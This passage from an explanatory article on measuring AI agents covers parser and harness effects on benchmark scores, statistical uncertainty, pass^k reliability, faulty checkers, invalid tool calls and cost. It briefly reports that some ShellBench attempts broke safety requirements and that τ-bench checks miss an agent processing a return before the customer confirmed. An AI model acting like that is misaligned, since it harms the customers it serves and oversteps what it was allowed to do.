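| unstructured.io | 31.1 | $2,670 |

The 19-point range is larger than the gap between the best and worst of the three models when given the same parsed archive. A single misread digit can make an otherwise correct calculation wrong, and a shifted column can put every number under the wrong heading.

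Databricks sells the parser that did best, so an independent comparison would be valuable. However, the way the team chose the questions should have put its parser at a disadvantage. The team ran two agents on text produced by this parser and left out the questions that both got right. OfficeQA Pro therefore has a higher proportion of questions on which the parser may have made a mistake.

The team also compared ways of searching the parsed archive. File search looks for exact words, as in the `grep` example. Vector search divides the documents into short passages and finds those closest in meaning to a query.

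| Search method | Claude Opus 4.6 (%) | GPT-5.4 (%) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File search | 57.1 | 51.1 | 42.9 | 50.4 |
| Vector search | 45.9 | 39.1 | 26.3 | 37.1 |
| Vector search with labelled passages | 49.6 | 49.6 | 33.8 | 44.3 |
| File search and labelled vector search | 53.4 | 51.9 | 45.1 | 50.1 |

Plain vector search did badly because a passage from the middle of a table can lose its headings. Adding the bulletin's date, the page header and the table's title to each passage recovered about half the loss.

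Opsahl-Ong and colleagues recommend combining file search with labelled vector search as the best balance of quality and cost. The combination was 6–13% cheaper than file search alone for two of the models but more expensive for Gemini, and its average score was no higher. A simple word search works well for questions about named quantities and dates if the parser has read the words correctly.

### Later scores and a second archive

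OpenAI's *Databricks brings GPT‑5.5 to enterprise agent workflows* (May 2026) announced that GPT-5.5 was the first model to exceed 50% on OfficeQA Pro in an agent harness. Databricks saw the largest gains in reading old and scanned documents. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.5 made 46% fewer errors than GPT-5.4. If GPT-5.5 scored just over 50%, that reduction implies that GPT-5.4 scored about 7%, which seems too low given GPT-5.4's other results. Either GPT-5.5 scored well above 50% or OpenAI counted errors differently.

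*System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (November 2026) uses the name OfficeQA Pro for a sample of 50 hard and 50 easy questions. The original OfficeQA Pro contains none of the questions that Databricks classed as easy, so later studies that use the name may not be using the same questions.

Higher scores might come from better retrieval in general or from methods tuned to these bulletins. To distinguish the two, Databricks built a second benchmark on an unfamiliar archive, described in *Introducing OfficeQA Pro V2* (summer 2026). The benchmark has 90 questions about roughly 120,000 pages of federal accounts from 1793 to 2024. Some pages use old spellings and abbreviate "ditto" as "do."

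Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 37.5% when each ran in its own company's agent harness, with GPT-5.6 Sol scoring 33.3%. The same four models averaged 52.8% in Genie, Databricks' agent, which uses the company's parser, and the best configuration reached 60%. The winning team in a university competition scored 63.3%.

Current agents still struggle with an unfamiliar archive, but these results do not show that earlier gains were specific to the bulletins. The new questions may be harder, because they draw on an average of 6.7 documents, compared with about two in OfficeQA Pro. Parsing again appears to be a cause of the difference between harnesses. Claude Fable 5 in its standard harness repeatedly tried to parse large numbers of documents, at an average cost of $37.36 per run. Genie cut the cost to about a ninth and raised the score by 14.4 points.

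### Comparing the design with ToolQA's

OfficeQA Pro has 133 questions and ToolQA has 1,530, but they differ much less in variety because most of ToolQA's questions come from templates. OfficeQA Pro covers fewer than 133 distinct procedures, since some of its questions share one, such as fitting a straight line to several years of figures.

As with OfficeBench's tasks, people have to find and correct each error individually, and the team has revised some questions and answers since the first release. The small number of questions also makes average scores less precise. Each question is worth 0.75 points, so GPT-5.4's scores with file search and with the combined search differ by only one question.

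Databricks gave up writing questions by hand for the second benchmark because doing so was slow, expensive and hard to scale. Instead, an agent received a period, a topic, a method of analysis and a target number of documents, then searched the archive and wrote a question that fit these requirements. Other agents independently tried to solve each question, and people reviewed the ones that passed. This method can produce more varied questions than filling in a template, but it may exclude sound questions that the solving agents could not answer.

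The two teams also dealt with memorised answers differently. Zhuang and colleagues looked for data that models were unlikely to know, whereas Databricks accepted that models had probably seen some of the bulletins and filtered out questions they could answer without the archive. Databricks' approach is more direct, and the near-zero scores without the archive are evidence that models were not answering from memory, which recent ToolQA results lack. But the filter only covers the models available at the time. The questions and answers are now public, so a later model could have learned them in training, and an agent with web access might find them online. Anyone reporting a new score should therefore also test the model without the archive.

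## What a success rate leaves out

On OfficeQA Pro, changing the parser moved scores by up to 19 points with the same models. Every success rate depends on setup details like this, but people often quote the rate without them. Two agents with the same rate can also differ in how reliably they repeat a success, how many invalid calls they make and how much they cost to run.

### Two scores for GPT-4o on OfficeBench

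Wang and colleagues measured a 47.0% pass rate for GPT-4o on OfficeBench in 2024, and Alakuijala and colleagues later measured 89.9%. Both groups call the model GPT-4o, but almost everything else about their evaluations differs.

| | Score of 47.0% | Score of 89.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Version of GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 6 August 2024 |
| Guidance in the prompt | The task and the available operations | Documentation for all the tools, and hints tuned for GPT-4o |
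| How the agent acts | One operation at a time in the open application | Python code that can call any tool |
| Applications | Nine, including ChatGPT and Shell | Six |
| Tasks | All 300, including faulty ones | 89 test tasks from a repaired set of 286 |

Some of these changes explain very little of the difference in scores. GPT-4o passed 141 of the original 300 tasks, or 47%. Even if it had failed all 14 tasks that Alakuijala and colleagues later removed, leaving them out would have raised its score only to 141/286, or 49.3%. The mix of tasks matters even less. The later test had 31 tasks that used one application, 27 that used two and 31 that used three. With its 2024 pass rate in each group, GPT-4o would have scored 48.1% on that mix.

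The remaining gap of about 40 points comes from some combination of the newer model version, the hints, the Python actions, and the repairs to tasks and checkers. The hints probably account for much of it, since they raised untrained Llama from 14.6% to 81.3% in the same harness. Alakuijala and colleagues did not report a score for GPT-4o with documentation alone, which would have separated the effect of the hints from that of the other changes.

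The two figures therefore don't measure how much GPT-4o improved between May and August 2024. The relevant comparison for the trained Llama agent's 90.3% is 89.9%, which comes from the same tasks and tools. Comparing it with the 47.0% would also be misleading, because it would suggest that the training method nearly doubled the state of the art. Even the 89.9% depends on how long the researchers kept improving GPT-4o's prompt.

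### Comparing models and harnesses

Researchers have to run the same models in several harnesses on the same tasks to find out how much the harness matters. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) did this with 19 models and five harnesses in November and early December 2026. Its 100 tasks are everyday requests, such as choosing a restaurant using messages, saved listings and booking records that contradict one another. An agent passes only if it meets every requirement for correctness and safety.

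The table shows success rates in per cent for five of the models.

| Model | Pi | Hermes | OpenClaw | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3 | 64.7 | 62.4 | 55.4 | 64.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.0 | 65.3 | 60.0 | 63.0 | 60.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.6 | 64.7 | 63.0 | 53.2 | 63.6 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54.6 | 61.1 | 60.0 | 54.1 | 63.7 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 34.1 | 27.3 | 33.3 | 35.4 | 19.6 |

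The gap between the best and worst model in the same harness was typically 47.9 points, while the gap between the best and worst harness for the same model was typically 8.3, so choosing a strong model over a weak one matters far more than choosing the right harness. Among the five models with the highest averages, however, the typical gaps were 7.9 points between models and 9.6 between harnesses. This doesn't establish a general rule about strong models, because the five highest scorers were bound to have similar scores. But people choosing an agent usually compare the leading models, and the harness can change how those models rank. For example, GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 4.7 points in Codex but lost to it by 7.6 points in Claude Code.

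No harness was best for every model. The five harnesses averaged between 42.2% and 44.7% across the 18 models that ran in all of them. All five OpenAI models scored lowest in Claude Code, which Anthropic makes, but two of the three Claude models scored highest in Hermes rather than Claude Code. The results don't show which part of a harness causes a difference.

How much a model is set to reason can also affect its success rate more than the choice of model does. Koc and colleagues ran each model at three levels of reasoning effort. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 50.5% of attempts at the lowest level and 66.4% at the highest.

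Some harness effects come from time limits. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. With the normal time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex harness than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's standard harness. When the team allowed up to 32 times as long, most of the gap disappeared. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, it shrank from 30 points to 5. Terminus-2 was mainly slower, which may matter to someone waiting for an answer, but this does not mean that GPT-5.4 could not do the tasks in that harness.

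### Uncertainty from the choice of tasks

A benchmark contains a sample of the tasks an agent might face. With a different sample of the same kind, the agent would get a somewhat different score. For *N* independent tasks and a success rate *p*, the usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *N*)

The percentages that Alakuijala and colleagues report for OfficeBench imply 89 test tasks. GPT-4o's 93.5%, 88.9% and 87.1% for one, two and three applications match 29 out of 31, 24 out of 27 and 27 out of 31. That makes 80 passes out of 89, so the standard error is

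√(0.899 × 0.101 / 89) ≈ 0.032, or about 3 points.

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly 84% to 96%.

The trained Llama agent passed 241 of 267 attempts, or 90.3%, with three trials on each of 89 tasks. GPT-4o had one trial per task and passed 80 of 89, or 89.9%. At that rate it would have passed 240 of 267 attempts, so the trained agent's lead amounts to one success. The paper rightly describes the lead as narrow, but the result gives no reason to expect the trained agent to do better than GPT-4o on other OfficeBench tasks.

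The paper gives a standard error of 0.7 points for the trained agent, much less than 3. This measures how much the score varied when the agent repeated the same 89 tasks. Runs with 79, 81 and 81 passes would produce it. It doesn't account for the chance that another 89 tasks would have been easier or harder.

The standard error over trials can be much smaller than the standard error over tasks. DeepSeek-V3 scored 88.9% on two-application tasks in every trial, so its standard error over trials is 0.0. But there were only 27 such tasks, and its standard error over tasks is about 6 percentage points.

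Let *p*ₜ be the probability that an agent solves task *t*. If the agent attempts each of *N* tasks *n* times, the variance of its score, which is the square of the standard error, is

Var(*p*ₜ) / *N* + average of *p*ₜ(1 − *p*ₜ) / (*nN*)

The left-hand term comes from differences in difficulty between tasks, and the right-hand term from luck within each task. Increasing *n* reduces only the right-hand term, so repeated trials can't make up for having few tasks. Each figure in the table of models and harnesses above summarises 900 attempts at the same 100 tasks.

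Two agents that attempt the same tasks can be compared more precisely than their separate standard errors suggest, because a task that is hard for one is often hard for the other. The standard error of the difference between their scores depends mainly on how many tasks only one of them solves. Suppose two agents each attempt the 89 OfficeBench tasks once and get almost the same score, but get different results on eight tasks. The standard error of the difference is then about √8 / 89, or 3.2 percentage points. Treating the two scores as independent would give 4.5. Readers need the results for each task to calculate this, but most papers publish only averages.

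### Questions from the same template

The standard error formula assumes that tasks are independent, but questions from the same ToolQA template are not, because an agent that misunderstands a column will probably get most of them wrong.

Suppose a template supplies *m* questions. Each outcome counts as 1 or 0 and has variance *v*, and any two outcomes have correlation ρ. The variance of their total is

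*mv* + *m*(*m* − 1)ρ*v* = *mv* × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

If the questions were independent, the variance would be just *mv*. The factor in square brackets, called the design effect, multiplies that variance. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the number of independent questions that would be equally informative.

With 10 questions per template and a correlation of 0.5 between results within a template, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. A test of 100 questions then carries as much information as 100 / 5.5, or about 18, independent questions. If the correlation were 1, the test would carry as much information as 10 independent questions, one for each template.

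The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration. GPT-4's all-or-nothing results on 15 of WorkBench's 69 templates suggest a realistic value of about 0.35, assuming the templates' success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a common choice for modelling proportions. At that correlation, WorkBench's 690 tasks would give about as much information as 165 independent ones, and the standard error of GPT-4's score would be 3.8 points instead of 1.9.

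This correction is necessary only if the score is meant to predict performance on new kinds of question. If users only ask questions that fit the test's templates, all the uncertainty comes from the values that fill the blanks.

The held-out ToolQA test does need the correction. Its 30 or so templates would supply about 320 questions. If answers to questions from the same template had a correlation of 0.5, the test would provide about as much information as 55 independent questions, and the trained agent's 86.4% would have a standard error of nearly 5 points. GPT-4o scored 87.1% on the same questions, which is well within one standard error of the agent's score. Researchers can avoid estimating a correlation by calculating a success rate for each template and then computing the standard error from those rates.

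OfficeBench has a milder form of the same problem because many of its three-application tasks extend two-application ones. Its standard error of 3 points is therefore probably somewhat too small.

### Succeeding every time

An average of 60% could mean that an agent always solves the same 60% of tasks, or that it solves every task 60% of the time. Someone who delegates the same job every week would care about the difference. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, proposed a measure that separates the two cases. Written pass^k, it is the probability that an agent solves a task in all of *k* independent trials, averaged over tasks:

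pass^k = average over *t* of (*p*ₜ)ᵏ

In the example, pass^8 is 60% for the agent that always solves the same tasks, and 0.6⁸, or under 2%, for the other one.

Nobody knows *p*ₜ exactly, so it has to come from repeated trials. If an agent attempts a task *n* times and succeeds *c* times, the estimate for that task is

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* of the *n* trials. The estimate is the fraction of those choices in which every trial succeeded. For any particular choice of *k* trials, the probability that all of them succeed is (*p*ₜ)ᵏ. The average over all the choices therefore has the same expected value, which makes the estimate unbiased.

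Suppose an agent succeeds in three of four trials and *k* is 2. There are six pairs of trials, and in three of them both trials succeeded, so the estimate is 3/6 = 0.5. Squaring the observed rate would give 0.75² ≈ 0.56, but that method overestimates on average.

A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the probability of at least one success in *k* trials. It suits work such as programming, where a test can pick out the successful attempt, but it is a poor guide to customer service, where a failed first attempt may already have cancelled someone's order.

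In the retail part of τ-bench, agents handle 115 requests from simulated shoppers. GPT-4o solved about 61% of tasks in a single trial, but its pass^8, the chance of solving the same task in all eight trials, was about 25%.

It might seem that pass^8 should be even lower, because 0.61⁸ is about 2%. That calculation would be right if every task had the same 61% chance of success. But tasks differ in difficulty, and easy ones keep succeeding. Suppose GPT-4o always solved a quarter of the tasks and solved the others 48% of the time. Its average would be

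0.25 + 0.75 × 0.48 = 0.61

and its pass^8 would be

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.48⁸ ≈ 0.25.

Both match the reported results. The real mix of difficulties is surely less simple, but any variation between tasks raises pass^8 above 2%. The results therefore suggest that GPT-4o was reliable on a minority of the tasks and inconsistent on many of the rest.

Current agents are inconsistent. On ShellBench, Koc and colleagues ran each combination of model, harness and effort level three times per task. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of single attempts. It passed all three attempts in 48.8% of the sets of three and at least one in 75.1%, so about a quarter of the sets contained both passes and failures. Across all the models, 42.9% of single attempts passed, and all three attempts passed in 26.5% of sets. If every attempt had independently had the same 42.9% chance of passing, that second figure would have been about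 8%.

Some of this variation may come from the test rather than the agent. A language model marks 90 of ShellBench's 100 tasks and might judge similar work differently each time. In τ-bench, another language model plays the shopper and can phrase the same request in new ways. An agent in a real shop would also have to handle varied wording, but inconsistent marking is a fault in the test.

### Checkers that give the wrong verdict

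More tasks and more trials make a score more precise, but they don't correct a faulty checker. Let *s* be the true success rate, *r* the share of good work that the checker rejects and *a* the share of bad work that it accepts. The reported rate is

*s*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *s*)*a*

Suppose a checker rejects 5% of good work and accepts 20% of bad work. An agent with a true success rate of 80% will then score 80%, made up of 76% from good work and 4% from bad work. The score is right, even though some of the verdicts are wrong. An agent with a true rate of 40% will score 38% + 12% = 50%. The measured gap between the two agents is therefore 30 points, while the real gap is 40.

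ToolQA's exact matching can reject correct numbers, and some of OfficeBench's published checks can accept an empty file, but nobody has measured the rates of these errors, *r* and *a*, for either benchmark. Terminal-Bench provides better evidence of how much such errors matter, because Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on it before and after repairing it. Although people and language models had reviewed the tasks before version 2.0 was released, users filed more than 50 defect reports within months. The team eventually revised 28 of the 89 tasks to make version 2.1.

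The table shows average success rates for five of the revised tasks.

| Task | Before (%) | After (%) | What the team revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| polyglot-c-py | 5.0 | 80.0 | Tests |
| caffe-cifar-10 | 5.0 | 69.2 | Instructions, environment, tests and resource limits |
| sam-cell-seg | 0.0 | 53.3 | Instructions and tests |
| query-optimize | 50.0 | 43.3 | Instructions and time limit |
| overfull-hbox | 53.3 | 36.7 | Reference solution |

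On polyglot-c-py, agents often produced valid solutions that the tests rejected. On overfull-hbox, the checker accepted wrong answers because a broken build had left it with nothing to compare the output against. On query-optimize, the checker required agents to leave a database file unchanged, byte for byte, but the instructions didn't mention this.

Sixteen of the 28 tasks had a mismatch between the instructions and the tests. Twelve had broken because something outside the benchmark had changed, such as a software package or a website. Eight had problems with the environment, such as too little memory. Some tasks had more than one kind of defect. Outside changes will keep happening, so even a benchmark that was sound at release needs rechecking.

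The repairs changed agents' scores by up to 12 points and their ranks by up to three places. Strong agents generally gained the most, because 19 of the repaired tasks were hard and weaker agents rarely solved them anyway. The two weakest agents lost accuracy. A faulty benchmark can therefore understate the progress of the best agents while leaving weaker agents' scores nearly unchanged.

How maintainers fix a mismatch between a task's instructions and its tests also affects the task's difficulty. Z.ai, a Chinese AI company, had earlier released a corrected version of Terminal-Bench, editing the instructions to describe what the tests expected. Buchanan and colleagues more often changed the tests to accept any correct solution, because telling the agent what the tests expect can give away part of the answer.

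*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, by Zhu and colleagues, provides a checklist that Buchanan and colleagues adapted for their audit. The checklist separates task validity (whether a task tests the intended ability) from outcome validity (whether the verdict matches what the agent achieved). A task with too little memory lacks task validity even if its checker is perfect. The checker for overfull-hbox lacked outcome validity.

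The audit used language models to find defects, and people reviewed the findings. It flagged 71% of the tasks that the team later revised, and 57% of its flags were on tasks the team revised. An audit with this accuracy can help reviewers choose which tasks to check, but it isn't reliable enough to decide what to change.

Language models that mark tasks have similar limits. On ShellBench, Koc and colleagues had people mark a sample of the requirements without seeing the model's verdicts. They agreed with the model on 250 of 278 requirements, confirming 186 of its 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 failures. Because one failed requirement fails the whole task, the overall agreement of 90% understates the effect of wrong failures. The team did not compare verdicts on whole tasks.

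### Invalid calls on the way to a correct result

Checkers that inspect only the result score an agent that made no mistakes the same as one that made several and recovered. In *Prefix Executability*, Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026) recorded where each run first went wrong. They define a tool call as executable if the tool exists, the arguments fit its specification, the necessary conditions hold and any value it refers to is available. For example, a call to delete a contact isn't executable if the agent hasn't yet found the contact's identifier.

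In one comparison, two GPT-5.4 agents attempted 200 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. One wrote a plan and followed it, while the other had a language model check its plan before acting. Both completed 94% of the tasks, but the agent without the check avoided invalid calls in only 47% of its runs, compared with 94% for the other.

Let *q* be the share of runs without an invalid call, *s* the success rate in those runs and *r* the success rate in the others. Then

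success rate = *qs* + (1 − *q*)*r*

An agent based on Llama 4 Maverick, again with an unchecked plan, succeeded in 148 of 200 runs (74%), but 138 of those successful runs (93%) included at least one invalid call. Only 10 of the 200 runs had no invalid call, and all 10 succeeded.

An agent that recovers from an invalid call shows a useful skill, and a rejected query to a read-only table does no harm. Invalid calls matter more when every attempt costs money, or when a failure halfway through a job leaves it partly done.

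The measure also doesn't capture whether a valid call is the right one. An agent that deletes the wrong meeting has still made an executable call, and detecting that damage requires a check for side effects like the one in WorkBench.

However, checking plans in advance gave agents no consistent advantage on airline and retail tasks from τ³-bench, a successor to τ-bench. Rezaeian and colleagues suggest that conversations with customers can make a plan out of date, though they did not test this explanation.

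### Calls, tokens and money

In *Beyond Task Success*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) introduced TAE-Bench, which measures how much work agents do to reach an answer. They ran 27 models in the same harness on 191 tasks, such as auditing expense claims. In 43 of these tasks, the agent had to work out a strategy instead of following given rules. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3.1-Pro each solved 28 of the 43, though not necessarily the same 28.

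| Model | Solved | Average tool calls | Average tokens | Calls that contributed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 28 of 43 | 26.2 | 934,000 | 52.4 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 28 of 43 | 62.4 | 4,850,000 | 33.9 |

The last column covers successful runs only. To calculate it, people worked through each task and drew up an evidence graph, a network of the facts and intermediate results that an agent might need. A call contributes if it produces something in the graph that the agent did not yet have, or prepares for a later call that does. Double-checking a blurry receipt may therefore not count. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a graph can omit useful exploration, and that obtaining a fact doesn't prove that the agent used it.

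Counting calls can also mislead. In an audit of 32 receipts, four models reached the right result. GPT-6.1 Sol combined the receipts into four sheets and needed 14 calls in 12 rounds of output. GPT-6.1 Terra made 50 calls but needed only 9 rounds, because it requested the text of all 32 receipts in two batches. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made 85 calls in 58 rounds. Across all the models, the number of rounds predicted token use better than the number of calls, since a model reprocesses its history in each round.

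The agents also differ greatly in how many tokens they use on ToolQA and OfficeBench. The table shows the average number of tokens per test task in the study by Alakuijala and colleagues.

| Agent | ToolQA, input | ToolQA, output | OfficeBench, input | OfficeBench, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, tuned hints | 77,736 | 527 | 60,951 | 776 |
| DeepSeek-V3, tuned hints | 59,056 | 552 | 58,728 | 931 |
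| Llama, tuned hints | 74,950 | 449 | 72,541 | 604 |
| Trained Llama, round 3 | 5,564 | 460 | 9,933 | 630 |

On OfficeBench, the trained agent succeeded on only one more of the 267 tasks than GPT-4o, but it read about a sixth as many tokens. On ToolQA, it read a fourteenth as many. These reductions are much better evidence for the training method than the one extra success.

Training the agent took about 20 hours of computing for ToolQA and 33 for OfficeBench. Compared with untrained Llama using the long prompt, the trained agent saved about four minutes per ToolQA task and nearly eight per OfficeBench task. The team calculated that these savings made up for the training time after 285 tasks on ToolQA and 255 on OfficeBench. This calculation excludes the eight to ten hours that researchers spent on the corrective hints for each benchmark.

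Prices per token differ between models, so token counts alone don't show which model costs less to use. Koc and colleagues estimated costs on ShellBench from list prices. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 61.4% of attempts at about $0.19 per attempt, and GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% at about $1.10. Dividing cost by success rate gives about $0.31 per success for GPT-6.1 Sol and $1.76 for GPT-6 Astra. A user would need a strong reason to pay nearly six times as much for a success rate 1.1 percentage points higher, but the more expensive model might be worth it if it solves particular tasks that the cheaper one cannot.

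### The case for a single outcome score

There are good reasons to keep the success rate as the main result. Someone who asks for a meeting wants it in the calendar and may not care how it got there. Measuring the process requires more human judgement and can penalise methods that nobody anticipated. Liu and colleagues needed graphs with 11,846 facts and results to judge the calls in 191 tasks. Combining accuracy, cost and reliability in one index would require weights, and a hospital and a student would choose different ones.

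Yao and colleagues give a similar defence of checking only the outcome. Conversations with customers can take many routes, so τ-bench compares the final database with the one correct result and checks the agent's replies for required facts. This is fast and needs no human marker. They accept that it misses some rule violations, such as an agent processing a return before the customer has confirmed it.

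Rankings can also stay almost the same when a benchmark has many errors. After Terminal-Bench was repaired, the new ranking of the 19 agents had a correlation of 0.958 with the old one, where 1 would mean an identical order. A success rate is therefore usually good enough to tell a strong agent from a weak one under the same conditions. It is much less reliable for choosing between agents a few points apart, or for predicting how an agent will perform in a different harness.

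Designers can recover some of the missing information by defining success more strictly. On ShellBench, 40,871 attempts met every requirement for correctness, but 11.2% of these failed because they broke a safety requirement. But a stricter definition can also make the score harder to interpret. In the restaurant task, 828 of 846 attempts chose the right place, but only 220 passed. Most of the others failed only because they did not name all the files that supported the choice. It was fair to fail them, since the request had asked for those files, but someone who saw only the 26% success rate would probably assume that agents had picked the wrong restaurant.

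### What to state alongside a score

Most of these problems are manageable if researchers publish a few more details with each result:

- the exact model version, and the harness with its tools, hints and limits on time or steps
- the version of the benchmark, any tasks removed or repaired, and any templates or related tasks that appear in both training and testing
- the number of successes and tasks, with a standard error over tasks, or over templates if tasks share them
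- the number of trials per task, and pass^k if users will depend on repeated success
- how often people agreed with the checker on a sample of both passes and failures
- invalid calls, unwanted changes, and the average time and cost, with failed runs included.

In a later OfficeBench test, the 6 August 2024 version of GPT-4o passed 80 of 89 test tasks in a single trial, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points. It wrote Python, had 20 tools and followed hints tuned on other tasks from the same repaired benchmark. It read an average of 60,951 tokens per task. Nobody has reported how often the checker was wrong or how many of the 80 tasks GPT-4o would pass again.
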